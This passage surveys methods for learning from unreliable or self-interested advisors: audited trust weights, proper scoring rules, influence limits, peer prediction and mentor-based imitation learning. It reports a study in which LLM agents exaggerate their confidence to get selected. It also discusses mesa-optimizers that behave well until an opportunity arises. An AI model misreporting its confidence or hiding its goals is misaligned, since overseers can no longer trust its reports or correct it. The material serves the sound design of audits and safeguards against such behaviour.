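Like the discussion so far, Ghasemi and Crowley's *Objective Decoupling* paper assumes that each advisor is either reliable or unreliable. Its method gives each evaluator one trust weight and uses the exponential weights algorithm to lower it whenever a random audit contradicts that evaluator. In one test, a simulated agent crossed a grid containing a goal, deadly lava and a worthless "candy" square. Four fifths of the evaluators praised the candy and understated the danger of the lava. The audits revealed the true penalty for stepping into lava, which exposed these evaluators, and the agent learned to ignore them. Evaluators who lied only about the candy would have passed those audits.

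Giving each advisor a single trust weight can lead to avoidable mistakes, as the running example shows. Suppose ten of the sixteen advisors are always right on 8,000 ordinary questions and always wrong on 2,000 contested ones, while the other six are right 75% of the time on both kinds. The ten have the better overall record, 80% against 75%. A decision-maker who follows them makes 2,000 mistakes but has zero regret, because no single advisor did better. Trusting the ten on ordinary questions and the six on contested ones would reduce the mistakes to 500.

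If the decision-maker knows which questions belong to which topic, it can run exponential weights separately on each topic. About 100 of 500 random checks fall on contested questions, and the regret bounds are 235 for the contested topic and 471 for the rest. The total of 706 is higher than the 527 for a single set of weights, but regret is now measured against the best advisor on each topic instead of the best advisor overall.

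Usually nobody has drawn the boundary between the topics. Ghasemi and Crowley propose a method, CESA-LinUCB, that learns a separate boundary for each evaluator. It describes the situation in each round by a list of $d$ numbers, called the context, and proceeds as follows:

1. For each evaluator, it computes a trust score between 0 and 1 from the context.
2. It estimates the value of each action, adds a bonus for actions it knows little about, and takes the action with the highest total.
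3. The evaluators score that action.
4. With probability $p$, an audit reveals whether the action was good. The method raises the trust score, in similar contexts, of each evaluator who agreed with the audit and lowers the others.
5. It updates its estimate of the action's value, giving each evaluator's score a weight equal to the trust score.

The audits only teach the method whom to trust. It learns about the actions from the evaluators, who give scores in every round.

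### Why false trust costs more than false distrust

One of the two errors the method can make about an evaluator is trusting a dishonest one. Suppose the better of two actions is worth 0.6 and the other 0.4, and that two evaluators report these values honestly while three swap them. If the method trusts all five equally, the better action's average score is 0.48 and the worse one's is 0.52. Collecting more scores only reinforces the wrong ranking, so regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

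If the method distrusts the three liars and also, by mistake, one of the honest evaluators, its estimates are still right on average, but it needs about twice as many rounds to reach the same precision. Ghasemi and Crowley show that keeping only a fraction $\rho$ of the honest scores multiplies the regret bound by $1/\sqrt\rho$, a 41% increase if half are lost. They conclude that the method should be slow to trust evaluators. This holds only up to a point, because a method that distrusts every honest evaluator in some context has nothing to learn from in that context.

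### The regret bound

Ghasemi and Crowley give a regret bound of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{T\,d_{VC}}{p}} + d\sqrt{T} + \epsilon T,$$

leaving out logarithms. The first term comes from learning whom to trust. The VC dimension, $d_{VC}$, measures how complicated the boundary between honesty and lying can be, and is $d+1$ for a straight one. After $t$ rounds the method has seen about $pt$ audits, so it misjudges an evaluator with a probability of order $\sqrt{d_{VC}/(pt)}$. Adding this up over all the rounds gives the first term. The second term is the usual price of learning the values of actions, and the third allows for a small bias $\epsilon$ in the evaluators that the method counts as honest.

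More elaborate lies raise the bound, but the number of liars has little effect on it. Auditing four times as often halves the first term. The two-worlds argument shows that this dependence on the audit rate is unavoidable when audits are noisy. About $p\mu T$ audits fall in the disputed contexts, and they can't detect a gap smaller than about $1/\sqrt{p\mu T}$. A gap of that size produces a total loss on the order of $\sqrt{\mu T/p}$.

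For 10,000 rounds, contexts of 20 numbers and a 5% audit rate, the first two terms are each about 2,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. We can't conclude much about a run of this length from terms that large.

The formula may also understate the true regret. The proof adds at most 1 to the regret for each round in which the method trusts a liar, but the false scores from those rounds stay in the estimates, and the proof omits the regret they can cause by misleading later choices.

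Another assumption is that an audit is more likely than not to classify an evaluator correctly. An evaluator who approves everything agrees with every audit of a good action, so once the method chooses mostly good actions, most audits will count in that evaluator's favour. Auditing some actions that the method predicts will be bad would expose such evaluators more reliably.

### The simulation

Ghasemi and Crowley tested the method with ten simulated evaluators, five actions, and contexts of 20 numbers each. Two evaluators were honest. Three told the truth in half the contexts and reversed the values of the actions in the other half. The remaining five gave every action a score of about 1.

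The method's regret levelled off at around 100, while the regret of methods based on the mean or the median kept growing in proportion to the number of rounds. The median did worse than the mean. The learned trust scores matched the pattern of lies. Honest evaluators soon held most of the weight, those who approved everything held very little, and the weight of the other three varied with the context.

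Ghasemi and Crowley's description of this crowd as 80% adversarial overstates the difficulty. Evaluators who approve everything add the same amount to every action's average score, so they don't change which action looks best. The other five all tell the truth in half of the contexts. Plain averaging ranks the actions wrongly only in the other half, where three of the five lie.

They also varied the audit rate. Below about 1%, the method failed to learn whom to trust. Performance improved steeply up to about 5% and then levelled off. The 5% figure is probably specific to this set-up. In a run of 5,000 rounds, the length they used to compare contexts of different sizes, a 1% rate gives 50 audits and a 5% rate gives 250. The method has to learn 20 numbers for each evaluator, so 50 audits are very few. A longer run would reach 250 audits at a lower rate, and a more complicated pattern of lies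 would require more audits.

The data are synthetic, the mix of evaluators never changes, and nobody can tamper with the audits. Real evaluators might change their behaviour after losing influence, or become less careful over time. Ghasemi and Crowley mention a comparison method that learns from the audits alone, but they don't discuss its results, which would show how much the evaluators' scores add once the audits are available.

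### What aiming the audits would save

Random audits are wasteful if the lies are confined to a small share of the questions. If a share $\mu$ of questions is disputed, it takes $1/\mu$ random audits on average to reach a disputed one. That is five audits if 20% of questions are disputed and 50 if 2% are.

In the running example, suppose the advisors disagree only on the 2,000 contested questions and agree on all the ordinary ones. Moving all 500 checks to the contested questions lowers the regret bound on those questions from 235 to 105. The decision-maker could instead keep the bound at 235 by making only 100 checks, all on contested questions.

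The saving would be smaller in Ghasemi and Crowley's simulation. The three part-time liars lie in half of the contexts, so auditing only those contexts would save at most half of the audits. Disagreement alone wouldn't show which contexts to audit, because the evaluators who approve everything disagree with the honest ones in every context.

Auditing near the boundary between honesty and lying could reduce the number of audits much further. Awasthi and colleagues point out that when a learner can choose which examples to have labelled, the number of labels it needs often grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ instead of $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error it will accept. For an error of 1%, these are about 5 and 100, ignoring constant factors. Reductions this large are most likely when the boundary is simple and the audits are free of noise.

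*Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* (2015) describes a way to choose which answers to audit when there is one cheap, fallible labeler and one expensive expert. The method trains a second classifier to predict where the two will differ, and asks the expert only there. It trains this classifier to avoid predicting agreement where the labelers differ, because the method would then wrongly trust the fallible one. It also trains the classifier only on the region where the main learner still needs labels, because predicting differences everywhere would take more expert labels and bring no benefit.

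A method like this would need a different analysis from that of CESA-LinUCB, which relies on the audited contexts being a random sample. The decision-maker could vary the probability of an audit and divide each audited result by that probability, as in the earlier methods for checks made after the decision.

Some random audits are still needed even then, to catch mistakes that all the evaluators share. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tests this with AI judges whose scores help estimate what human reviewers would say. In one experiment, all the judges failed together on about 8% of cases. The estimates stayed valid because they relied on randomised human audits, not on the judges being accurate. Less accurate judges only increased the number of human labels needed.

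## Advisors who adapt their reports to gain influence

Some advisors care more about their influence or pay than about whether the decision-maker gets the answer right, and they adapt their reports to the rule that determines their reward. Pollsters are one example, because a low public rating can lose them business. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) studies what such advisors do when they know how the decision-maker will score them. It notes that forecasters already shade their reports to suit an audience. For example, some weather services report a 5% chance of rain as 25% because people dislike unexpected rain.

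The decision-maker can still learn from these advisors by choosing a scoring rule under which honest reports earn the most influence.

### Scoring rules that reward honesty

Suppose that advisors report probabilities, and a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 70% reports $p$. The Brier score is the squared difference between the report and the outcome, which is 1 for rain and 0 for no rain, so lower scores are better. The forecaster's expected score is

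$$0.7(1-p)^2 + 0.3p^2 = (p-0.7)^2 + 0.21.$$

An advisor who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening, and is penalized by the squared error of its reported probability $p$, has the smallest expected penalty at $p = 0.7$, where it equals 0.21. Hedging at 50% raises it to 0.25, and claiming certainty that the event will happen raises it to 0.30. For any belief $b$, the expected penalty is $(p-b)^2 + b(1-b)$, which is smallest only when the advisor honestly reports $p = b$. Scoring rules that always make the honest report the only best one are called strictly proper.

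Scoring by absolute error, the absolute difference between report and outcome, rewards exaggeration. The same forecaster's expected loss is $0.7(1-p) + 0.3p = 0.7 - 0.4p$, which keeps falling until $p = 1$. A false claim of certainty has an expected loss of 0.30, compared with 0.42 for an honest report of 70%. When Roughgarden and Schrijvers wrote, the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight rated pollsters mainly by absolute error.

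### How standard weighting can reward exaggeration

In Roughgarden and Schrijvers's model, each advisor wants to maximise their expected weight after the next outcome. The decision-maker multiplies each weight by $1-\eta\ell$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\ell$ is the advisor's loss. This factor is close to $e^{-\eta\ell}$ when $\eta$ is small. Because it is linear in the loss, advisors maximise their expected weight by minimising their expected loss. They therefore report honestly under the Brier score, but round every belief to 0 or 1 under absolute loss.

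Rounding destroys information about confidence. Suppose one of two equally weighted advisors thinks "yes" is 49% likely and the other is certain of "yes". Their average belief in "yes" is 74.5%, but under absolute loss the first advisor reports 0 and the second reports 1, so the decision-maker sees a tie.

The usual regret bound still holds, but it compares the decision-maker with the advisors' reports instead of their beliefs. Roughgarden and Schrijvers construct a case in which a decision-maker who follows the side with more total weight loses about four times as much as the best advisor would have lost by reporting honestly. With honest advisors, the factor is about two.

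Switching to a strictly proper score makes the advisors honest, but the weights then no longer track the loss that the decision-maker cares about. Here is a version of their construction for 10,000 yes/no decisions, with three honest advisors whom the decision-maker weights by Brier score:

1. For 8,000 questions, A always says 50%, B is certain of "no" and C is certain of "yes". An opponent makes the decision-maker wrong every time, which makes B and C wrong 4,000 times each.
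2. A's absolute loss is also 4,000, at one half per question. But A's total Brier score is only 2,000, against 4,000 for the other two, so A has the most weight.
3. For the last 2,000 questions, A is certain of the wrong answer, B is certain of the right one and C says 50%. A's lead lasts until the end, so the decision-maker follows A.

The decision-maker makes 10,000 mistakes, while B's total loss is 4,000. Choosing at random in proportion to weight would still lead to at least 5,000 mistakes on average. The regret is therefore at least 1,000, and it grows in proportion to the length of the run. Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that regret of this kind is unavoidable for absolute loss under a broad class of weighting rules, whether or not the rules make advisors honest.

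Their simulations are more encouraging. Ten advisors switched at random between being well informed and poorly informed for 10,000 rounds. Under strictly proper scores, the decision-maker's loss was about 2% higher than the best advisor's, compared with 15% to 20% when advisors exaggerated their reports under the standard rule. After 200,000 rounds, the figures were 0.3% and 14%. The proper scores performed about equally well, so getting honest reports seems to matter more than which proper score the decision-maker uses.

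### Influence as a share of the total

An advisor's influence depends on its share of the total weight, since doubling every advisor's weight doesn't change whom the decision-maker follows. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) therefore assumes that advisors want a larger share. Under this assumption, even the Brier score doesn't guarantee that advisors report honestly.

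Suppose there are 16 advisors with equal weight, and a Brier score of 1 halves an advisor's weight. Fifteen are certain the answer is "no", and the sixteenth thinks "yes" and "no" are equally likely. If the answer is "yes", the other fifteen each lose half their weight, so any weight the sixteenth keeps is a larger share of the total. A good score therefore increases the sixteenth advisor's share more if the answer is "yes", so it maximises its expected share by reporting about a 64% chance of "yes", even though it believes the chance is 50%.

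Plain yes/no answers have the same problem. Suppose each mistake halves an advisor's weight, and an advisor who thinks "yes" is 60% likely expects the other fifteen to say "yes". Agreeing with them leaves its share of the total weight at 6.25%. Saying "no" raises the share to 11.8% if "no" is right and lowers it to 3.2% otherwise, for an average of 6.6%. So the advisor expects to gain by giving the answer it thinks is less likely. At the learning rate of 0.047 from the running example, disagreeing helps only if the advisor thinks "yes" is less than about 51% likely.

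Freeman and colleagues repair the rule by updating the shares directly. If advisor $i$ has share $\pi_i$ and loss $\ell_i$, and $\bar\ell$ is the average loss of all advisors, weighted by share, the new share is

$$\pi_i\bigl(1-\eta(\ell_i-\bar\ell)\bigr).$$

This works like a betting pool. Each advisor stakes a fraction $\eta$ of its share, and those with below-average losses get back more than they staked. The shares add up to 1 without rescaling, and an advisor's expected share depends linearly on its own expected loss. With a proper score, an advisor therefore does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report. In the yes/no example, a lone dissenter now gains as much by being right as it loses by being wrong, so it should dissent only if it thinks "no" is more likely.

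The regret bound follows from the fact that the best advisor's share can't exceed 1. That share starts at $1/N$ and is multiplied by $1-\eta(\ell_i-\bar\ell)$ in each round. Taking logarithms and using $\ln(1-x) \ge -x-x^2$ for $x \le 1/2$ gives a regret of at most

$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \eta T,$$

which is $2\sqrt{T\ln N}$ at the best learning rate. For the running example this is 333, compared with 118 for exponential weights when the advisors are honest anyway.

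The rule also works with 500 random checks, if the decision-maker updates the shares only after a check. Advisors can't influence which questions the decision-maker checks, so honesty is still best. The regret bound is 74 on the checked questions and about 1,490 over the whole run, compared with 527 for exponential weights.

Freeman and colleagues tested the rule on forecasts of 267 American football games from a public contest. Given the same forecasts, it had almost the same regret as the standard $1-\eta\ell$ rule. The test shows that the repair reduces accuracy only slightly, but it doesn't measure how much honest reporting improves accuracy, because the rule couldn't influence forecasts that had already been made.

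Keeping advisors honest adds more regret when the decision-maker sees only the report of the advisor it follows. The version of the rule for this case has regret of order $T^{2/3}$, and *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) reports that no choice of the rule's parameters improves this order in the worst case.

Advisors who plan several rounds ahead can also gain slightly by misreporting under the repaired rule. Freeman and colleagues propose an alternative that holds a lottery for each past question, giving better odds to advisors with better scores, and then follows the advisor with the most wins. They prove that honesty is best even for advisors who plan ahead, but not that average regret tends to zero. *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) studies how to achieve both.

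### Making newcomers earn their influence

These rules remove the reward for misreporting, but an advisor may want influence to abuse it, for example by lying while trusted and then regaining trust. A seller might open hundreds of accounts on a recommendation site to promote its own products. In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami (2008) describe the Influence Limiter, a defence they introduced in 2007. It gives every new account almost no influence and lets the account earn more by improving the site's predictions.

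With Brier scores, a simple version works like this:

1. Each account starts with a credit of $R = c/n$, where $n$ is the number of fake accounts to guard against and $c$ is the total harm that the site will tolerate.
2. The accounts give their predictions in turn. If the site's current prediction is $q$ and the account says $p$, the site moves a fraction $\beta = \min(1, R)$ of the way from $q$ to $p$.
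3. Once the site learns the truth, it adds $\beta$ times the Brier score of $q$ minus the Brier score of $p$ to the account's credit. The credit rises if $p$ was the better prediction and falls if it was worse.

Because the Brier score is convex, moving a fraction $\beta$ of the way towards a bad prediction does at most $\beta$ times the harm of moving all the way. An account therefore loses at least as much credit as the harm it does. Its credit can't fall below zero, because it drops by at most $\beta$ in one round. So one account can do at most $c/n$ more harm than good, and $n$ accounts together can do at most $c$ in net harm, however they coordinate.

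If $c = 1$ and $n = 1{,}000$, each account starts with a credit of 0.001, and all 1,000 clones together can add at most 1 to the site's total Brier score, as much as one completely wrong prediction made with certainty. With equal starting weights, the clones would begin with 98% of the influence.

The limit makes the site ignore most of what a good newcomer says at first. Suppose the site would otherwise predict 50% on every question, and a newcomer is certain and right every time. Its credit grows by a quarter with each question, so it takes 31 questions to gain full influence. It would have reduced the total Brier score over those questions by 7.75 if it had had full influence from the start. Under the limit it reduces the total by only 1.6, so the site loses about 6.2 of the possible improvement. Guarding against a million clones instead of a thousand doubles the wait to 62 questions and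 raises the loss to about 14.

Less accurate newcomers take much longer to gain full influence. One who is right 60% of the time and honestly reports 60% confidence typically needs about 1,360 questions.

Resnick and Sami prove that the limiter discards at most on the order of $\log(n/c)$ information from each honest account, and that any method with the same protection must discard this much in the worst case. Information is lost because a site can't quickly tell skill from luck. Among 1,000 accounts that guess at random, about one will get its first ten yes/no questions right, so the site can't safely trust an account after ten right answers. If the number of clones is unlimited, a site that wants full protection has to ignore everyone.

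The limiter works more slowly and less well when the site can check few answers, because credit can change only when the site learns the truth. If the site checks 5% of questions at random, the perfect newcomer needs about 620 questions to gain full influence, and the 60% newcomer will probably not gain it within 500 checks. Accounts can also do harm between checks, so the limit on expected harm rises from $c$ to $20c$.

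The limiter also counts only the immediate harm of each rating, but a false rating can mislead the site's later predictions too. Resnick and Sami leave this kind of attack to future work.

### Checks as a deterrent

The Influence Limiter caps the harm that lies can do, but the threat of a check can prevent some lies altogether. Suppose a lie gains the advisor $g$ if nobody checks it. With probability $p$, the decision-maker checks the answer, cancels the gain and imposes a penalty $F$. Lying doesn't pay on average if

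$$pF \ge (1-p)g.$$

If a lie gains 100 and the decision-maker checks 5% of answers, the penalty has to be at least 1,900. If the decision-maker checks 20%, as in the Gujarat experiment, a penalty of 400 is enough. (The earlier figure of twenty times the gain applies if a liar who is caught keeps it.)

Large penalties may be impossible to collect. If an advisor can lose at most 500, perhaps because that is the value of its future fees, the decision-maker has to check each answer with a probability of at least $100/(100+500)$, or one in six, to deter lying. Covering all 10,000 questions would then take 1,667 checks. A budget of 500 checks would cover only 3,000 questions, which may be enough if the decision-maker knows where advisors are tempted to lie. Clones weaken deterrence further, because a party that can drop one name and return under another has little to lose, unless it has to pay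 a deposit for each account.

Honest advisors also pay penalties if the decision-maker can't tell a lie from a mistake after a check. Suppose an honest advisor is wrong 5% of the time, while a lie is always wrong. Lying then raises the chance of a penalty after a check by 95 percentage points instead of 100, so the penalty has to rise from 1,900 to 2,000 to deter lying. An honest advisor pays an average of $0.05 \times 0.05 \times 2{,}000 = 5$ per question, or 50,000 over the whole run. The decision-maker would have to add this to the advisor's fee, or honest advisors might leave.

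### Rewarding agreement among peers

Peer prediction schemes reward advisors for agreeing with one another, which might reduce the number of checks needed. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) examines these schemes for students who grade one another's essays. If everyone else reads carefully and reports honestly, a student does best by doing the same. But the students could also agree by grading on something they can see at a glance, such as an essay's length.

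They prove that no scheme can rule this out if it uses only the students' reports and no prior information about how honest grades are distributed. A signal that takes little effort to obtain can have the same statistical pattern as careful grades. Students who report it then earn the same rewards without the effort of careful grading, so every student is better off when nobody reads the essays.

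Checks solve the problem. The simplest scheme has a teaching assistant regrade a random share of the essays, rewards students for matching the assistant on those, and pays a fixed amount for the rest. If careful grading takes effort $c$, and a careful student earns $D$ more on a checked essay than a lazy one, reading carefully pays whenever the probability of a check is at least

$$p = \frac{c}{D}.$$

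Suppose a student would give up 1 point to avoid the effort, and a checked essay earns a careful student 8 points on average and a lazy one 3. Then checking 20% of the essays is enough to offset the effort, whatever the other students do.

Now replace the fixed payment with a reward for agreeing with peers. If everyone grades by length, they agree perfectly and earn 8 points on each unchecked essay, while a lone careful reader earns only 3. Reading carefully has to make up for this loss as well as the effort, so it pays only if

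$$5p \ge 1 + 5(1-p),$$

which requires checking 60% of the essays. Suppose that careful readers earn 6 points from agreeing with one another, because their judgements differ a little. The students would all prefer careful grading to grading by length once the teacher checks 43% of the essays, but grading by length would still be stable at that rate. The reward for agreement has therefore raised the number of checks needed.

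Gao and colleagues considered every peer-prediction scheme they knew of that doesn't need advance knowledge of how grades are distributed. They prove that these schemes need at least as many checks as the simple one to make honest grading the best outcome for everyone. The proof assumes that all the students see exactly the same low-effort signal and that the probability of a check doesn't depend on the reports. Gao and colleagues suggest that aiming checks at suspicious patterns of agreement might do better.

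The result is about what a scheme can guarantee, so it doesn't show that students will coordinate on a signal that takes little effort to observe. Some of the experiments that Gao and colleagues cite found honest reports, and another found collusion. Peer comparisons can also extend the reach of checks if the comparisons aren't all mutual. In a scheme by de Alfaro, Polychronopoulos and Shavlovsky, teaching assistants check a top layer of students, who serve as the standard for the next layer, and so on down. The top layer has reason to be honest, so each layer below it does too, if the students know which layer they are in.

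With the simple scheme, the teacher can also check fewer essays by making each check count for more. If the teacher checks only 5% of essays, a careful student has to earn 20 points more than a lazy one on each checked essay. This is easy when the reward is points or badges, but harder when it is money.

### Paying language-model agents for honest confidence

In some AI systems, several language-model agents each propose an answer or piece of evidence with a confidence level, and a platform passes on only the most confident proposals. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies how agents exaggerate their confidence to get selected, and designs payments to stop it.

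A Brier score alone isn't enough to stop agents from exaggerating. Suppose the platform has one slot, agent A believes its proposal has a 60% chance of being right, and agent B reports 70%. A can take the slot by reporting just over 70%, which worsens its expected Brier score by only about $0.1^2 = 0.01$. A benefits from exaggerating if selection is worth more to it than that loss.

One remedy, which Boutilier proposed in 2011, is to deduct the value of being selected from the agent's payment, so that only the Brier score matters. Zhou and colleagues also credit a selected agent if its proposal turns out to be right, and charge it for the value that the agents it displaced would have added, according to those agents' reports. In the example, A would expect a credit of 0.6 and a charge of 0.7. Exaggerating now costs A 0.11 instead of 0.01, so an agent that miscalculates slightly is less likely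 to take a slot it shouldn't have.

The platform audits each proposal with a fixed probability, including proposals it didn't select. As in the earlier methods for random checks, it divides the Brier payment and the credit for a right answer by that probability, so an agent's expected payment is the same as if the platform audited every proposal.

In the main experiment, six agents based on Qwen and DeepSeek models competed for two slots on 200 web-search tasks. Some agents decided what to report without help, and others saw a table with the expected payoff of each possible report. The last column of the following table gives the share of agents that started below the selection cutoff and then reported enough confidence to cross it.

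| Payment | Payoff table | Crossed the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Selection only | no | 95.8% |
| Selection and Brier score | no | 51.6% |
| Selection and Brier score | yes | 75.3% |
| Brier score, selection value deducted | yes | 2.1% |
| Full scheme | yes | 0.8% |

The agents responded strongly to the incentives, even without help. When selection was the only reward, they reported confidence an average of 22 percentage points higher than when they were neutrally asked to restate it. But Zhou and colleagues tested both remedies only with the payoff table or with a program that picked the best report, so the results don't show whether agents would be honest if they had to work out the payments themselves.

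Boutilier's simpler scheme also led to exactly the selection that honest reports would have produced on 92.5% of tasks, compared with 85.5% for the full scheme. The full scheme did better when the program's payoff estimates contained random errors. With moderate errors, 11.2% of choices under the full scheme changed the selection, compared with 18.6% under the simpler one.

Both schemes require the platform to know how much being selected is worth to an agent. When the platform's estimate was off by 5%, the share of tasks with the right selection fell from 100% to 46.5% under the full scheme and to about 15% under the simpler one. Zhou and colleagues also leave out collusion. If one owner runs several agents, some of them can report low confidence to reduce what the others pay for displacing them.

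Rare audits make the payments erratic. At an audit rate of 10%, the variance of the payments was 15 times as high as with full auditing in the web-search tasks, and 30 times as high in a second experiment, on diagnosing database faults. In more than half of the rounds, the platform audited none of the six agents. This might bother an agent that dislikes risk or needs a steady income, though not one that cares only about its average payment.

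Much of this variation is avoidable. Zhou and colleagues make a score payment only after an audit, equal to one minus the squared error, all divided by the audit probability. Take an agent that is 95% confident and right 95% of the time. At a 10% audit rate, its score payment averages 0.95 with a standard deviation of 2.9. The platform could instead pay 1 every time and, after an audit, deduct the squared error divided by the audit probability. The average payment and the incentives would be the same, but the standard deviation would fall to 0.64. But an agent would occasionally owe about nine times its usual payment, so the platform would need a deposit or some other way to collect.

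## Decisions in which one mistake cannot be undone

Penalties and weights make lying unprofitable on average and keep mistakes rare over the long run. That is enough if the decision-maker can survive each mistake and do better next time, but not if a single mistake can't be undone, as when a surgeon makes a fatal error.

A decision-maker can have low regret, meaning few more mistakes per decision than the best advisor, and still be almost certain to cause a disaster. With 16 advisors and 10,000 decisions, the exponential weights algorithm makes on average at most 118 more mistakes than the best advisor, if the decision-maker sees every outcome. Suppose it makes all 118 extra mistakes, and each has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of avoiding disaster is then 31%. Over a million decisions, the bound rises to 1,177 extra mistakes. Regret per decision, the usual measure of performance,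 improves tenfold, from 1.2% to 0.12%, but the chance of avoiding disaster falls below 1 in 100,000.

Most methods for such decisions rely on a mentor, a trusted person whom the decision-maker can ask before acting. Each question to the mentor is a check that prevents a mistake rather than detecting it afterward.

### Acting only when all advisors agree

Suppose again that one of the 16 advisors is perfect, and that the decision-maker keeps a list of advisors who have never been wrong. It acts on its own only when everyone on the list agrees. Otherwise, it asks the mentor, follows the mentor's answer and removes every advisor who disagreed with that answer.

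This method makes no mistakes and needs at most $N-1$ questions, or 15 in the running example. Checking every disagreement after acting takes just as many checks but, like halving, allows up to four mistakes, so the improvement comes entirely from asking before acting.

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) made this a general framework, in which a learner may say "I don't know" but must otherwise be right. In its example, a bar has one patron who starts fights and another who prevents them, and the owner wants to predict whether tonight's crowd will fight without knowing who those two are. With ten patrons, there are 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the owner has to say "I don't know" at most 89 times. If the owner instead learned the outcome for each of the 1,024 possible crowds separately, they could have to say it 1,024 times.

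Avoiding every mistake can require a very large number of questions. Suppose an action is safe only if certain conditions hold, and the decision-maker has to find out which of $n$ conditions matter. Li and colleagues note that a learner who is allowed to err makes at most $n+1$ mistakes, while one who may not err can need on the order of $2^{n/2}$ questions. With 40 conditions, the first learner makes at most 41 mistakes, while the second can need about a million questions. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) adds that storing all the remaining candidate rules can take an exponential amount of memory.

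*Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes the framework as the case where a mistake carries an infinite penalty and a question carries a finite one. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum show in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* that allowing even one mistake sharply reduces the number of questions. With 16 advisors and one mistake allowed, the decision-maker can follow the majority whenever at most five advisors dissent. If the majority is wrong, at most five advisors are left, and acting only when they all agree then takes at most four more questions. If six or more dissent, the decision-maker asks, which removes at least six advisors.

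Sayedi and colleagues compare this to finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall when only a few eggs can be broken. With one mistake allowed, they put the number of questions at about $\sqrt{2N}$. The table below gives the exact numbers, worked out by the same reasoning, and its last column adds 1,000 clones.

| Mistakes allowed | Most questions, 16 advisors | Most questions, 1,016 advisors |
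|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 1,015 |
| 1 | 4 | 43 |
| 2 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 |

These figures assume that the decision-maker finds out about each mistake. They also show how much clones matter when no mistake is acceptable.

If no advisor is perfect, colluders can outlast the honest advisors on the list, and a single unanimous lie may then be ruinous. Random spot checks don't solve this, because checking 5% of unanimous answers misses the first lie 95% of the time.

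### Imitating a mentor whose choices vary

One answer can't rule out an advisor if the mentor doesn't always choose the same action in the same situation. A doctor might prescribe a drug to seven in ten similar patients and ask the other three to wait. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, replace the perfect advisor with a set of candidate models, each of which gives the probability that the mentor will take each action. One of the models is true. Each round goes like this:

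1. The decision-maker ranks the models by their current weight. The starting weights express prior beliefs, and whenever the mentor acts, each model's weight is multiplied by the probability that it gave to the mentor's action.
2. A model counts as a leading model if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it.
3. The decision-maker gives each action the lowest probability that any leading model gives it.
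4. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability, the decision-maker asks the mentor to choose.

The weight update is Bayes' rule, which is equivalent to exponential weights with a learning rate of 1 and a loss equal to the negative log of the probability the model assigned to the observed data.

Here is an example with three models and $\alpha = 0.05$, which makes all three leading models.

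| Model | Weight | Drug | Wait | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Lowest probability | | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |

The decision-maker prescribes the drug with probability 0.5, waits with probability 0.2 and asks the mentor with probability 0.3. It never chooses surgery on its own. If it averaged the models by weight instead, it would operate on 2% of such patients, even if A is the true model and the mentor would operate on none of them.

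Suppose the decision-maker asks about two such patients and the mentor waits both times. The weights become 0.41 for A, 0.56 for B and 0.03 for C, so C is no longer a leading model. The lowest probabilities are now 0.5, 0.3 and 0, and the chance of asking falls to 0.2.

As long as the true model is among the leading ones, the decision-maker is never more likely to take an action on its own than the mentor would be. A malicious model therefore can't make it do anything the mentor wouldn't do, and can only make it ask the mentor more questions. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post announcing the paper, presents this as a defence against mesa-optimizers, learned models that pursue goals of their own and might predict well until an opportunity arises.

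### How strong the guarantees are

Let $w$ be the starting weight of the true model. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays among the leading ones for the whole run with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$. They also limit the questions. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking in round $t$ and there are $A$ possible actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \theta_t^3\right] \le \frac{A}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

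This holds for an endless run, so the rate of asking has to fall towards zero, although the decision-maker may never stop asking entirely. If the true model stays among the leading ones, the decision-maker's own choices also converge to the mentor's.

Since $\alpha$ has to be well below $w$, the limit grows with the fourth power of $1/w$, so halving the true model's starting weight raises the limit about sixteenfold. For 16 equally weighted models, two actions and 99% confidence that the true model is never dropped, $\alpha$ is 1/1,600 and the limit is about 3.2 trillion. The bound then guarantees an average asking rate below 5% only after 26 quadrillion decisions. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence on $w$ a weakness and don't know whether it can be improved. They suggest letting the mentor make all the decisions at first, which quickly raises the true model's weight unless many models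 behave almost identically.

The guarantee about dangerous events is strongest for things the mentor would never do, which have zero probability as long as the true model stays among the leaders. It is weaker for things the mentor does rarely, because the decision-maker can take an action with up to $1+\theta_t$ times the mentor's probability, counting both its own choices and the mentor's answers. These factors multiply over the run. Cohen and colleagues prove that events that are very unlikely under the mentor stay unlikely, but with the numbers above and 10,000 decisions, their bound is informative only for events whose probability under the mentor is below about 1 in $10^{3{,}000{,}000}$.

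Their toy experiment went much better than these bounds suggest. A simulated travel agent recommends restaurants to three demanding clients. For each request, the agent decides which of four features, such as a Michelin star, the restaurant should have. It includes each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client, which makes $3^{12}$, or about 530,000, possible models. A client quits if a feature they always want is missing, or if the recommendations clearly don't follow their preferred probabilities.

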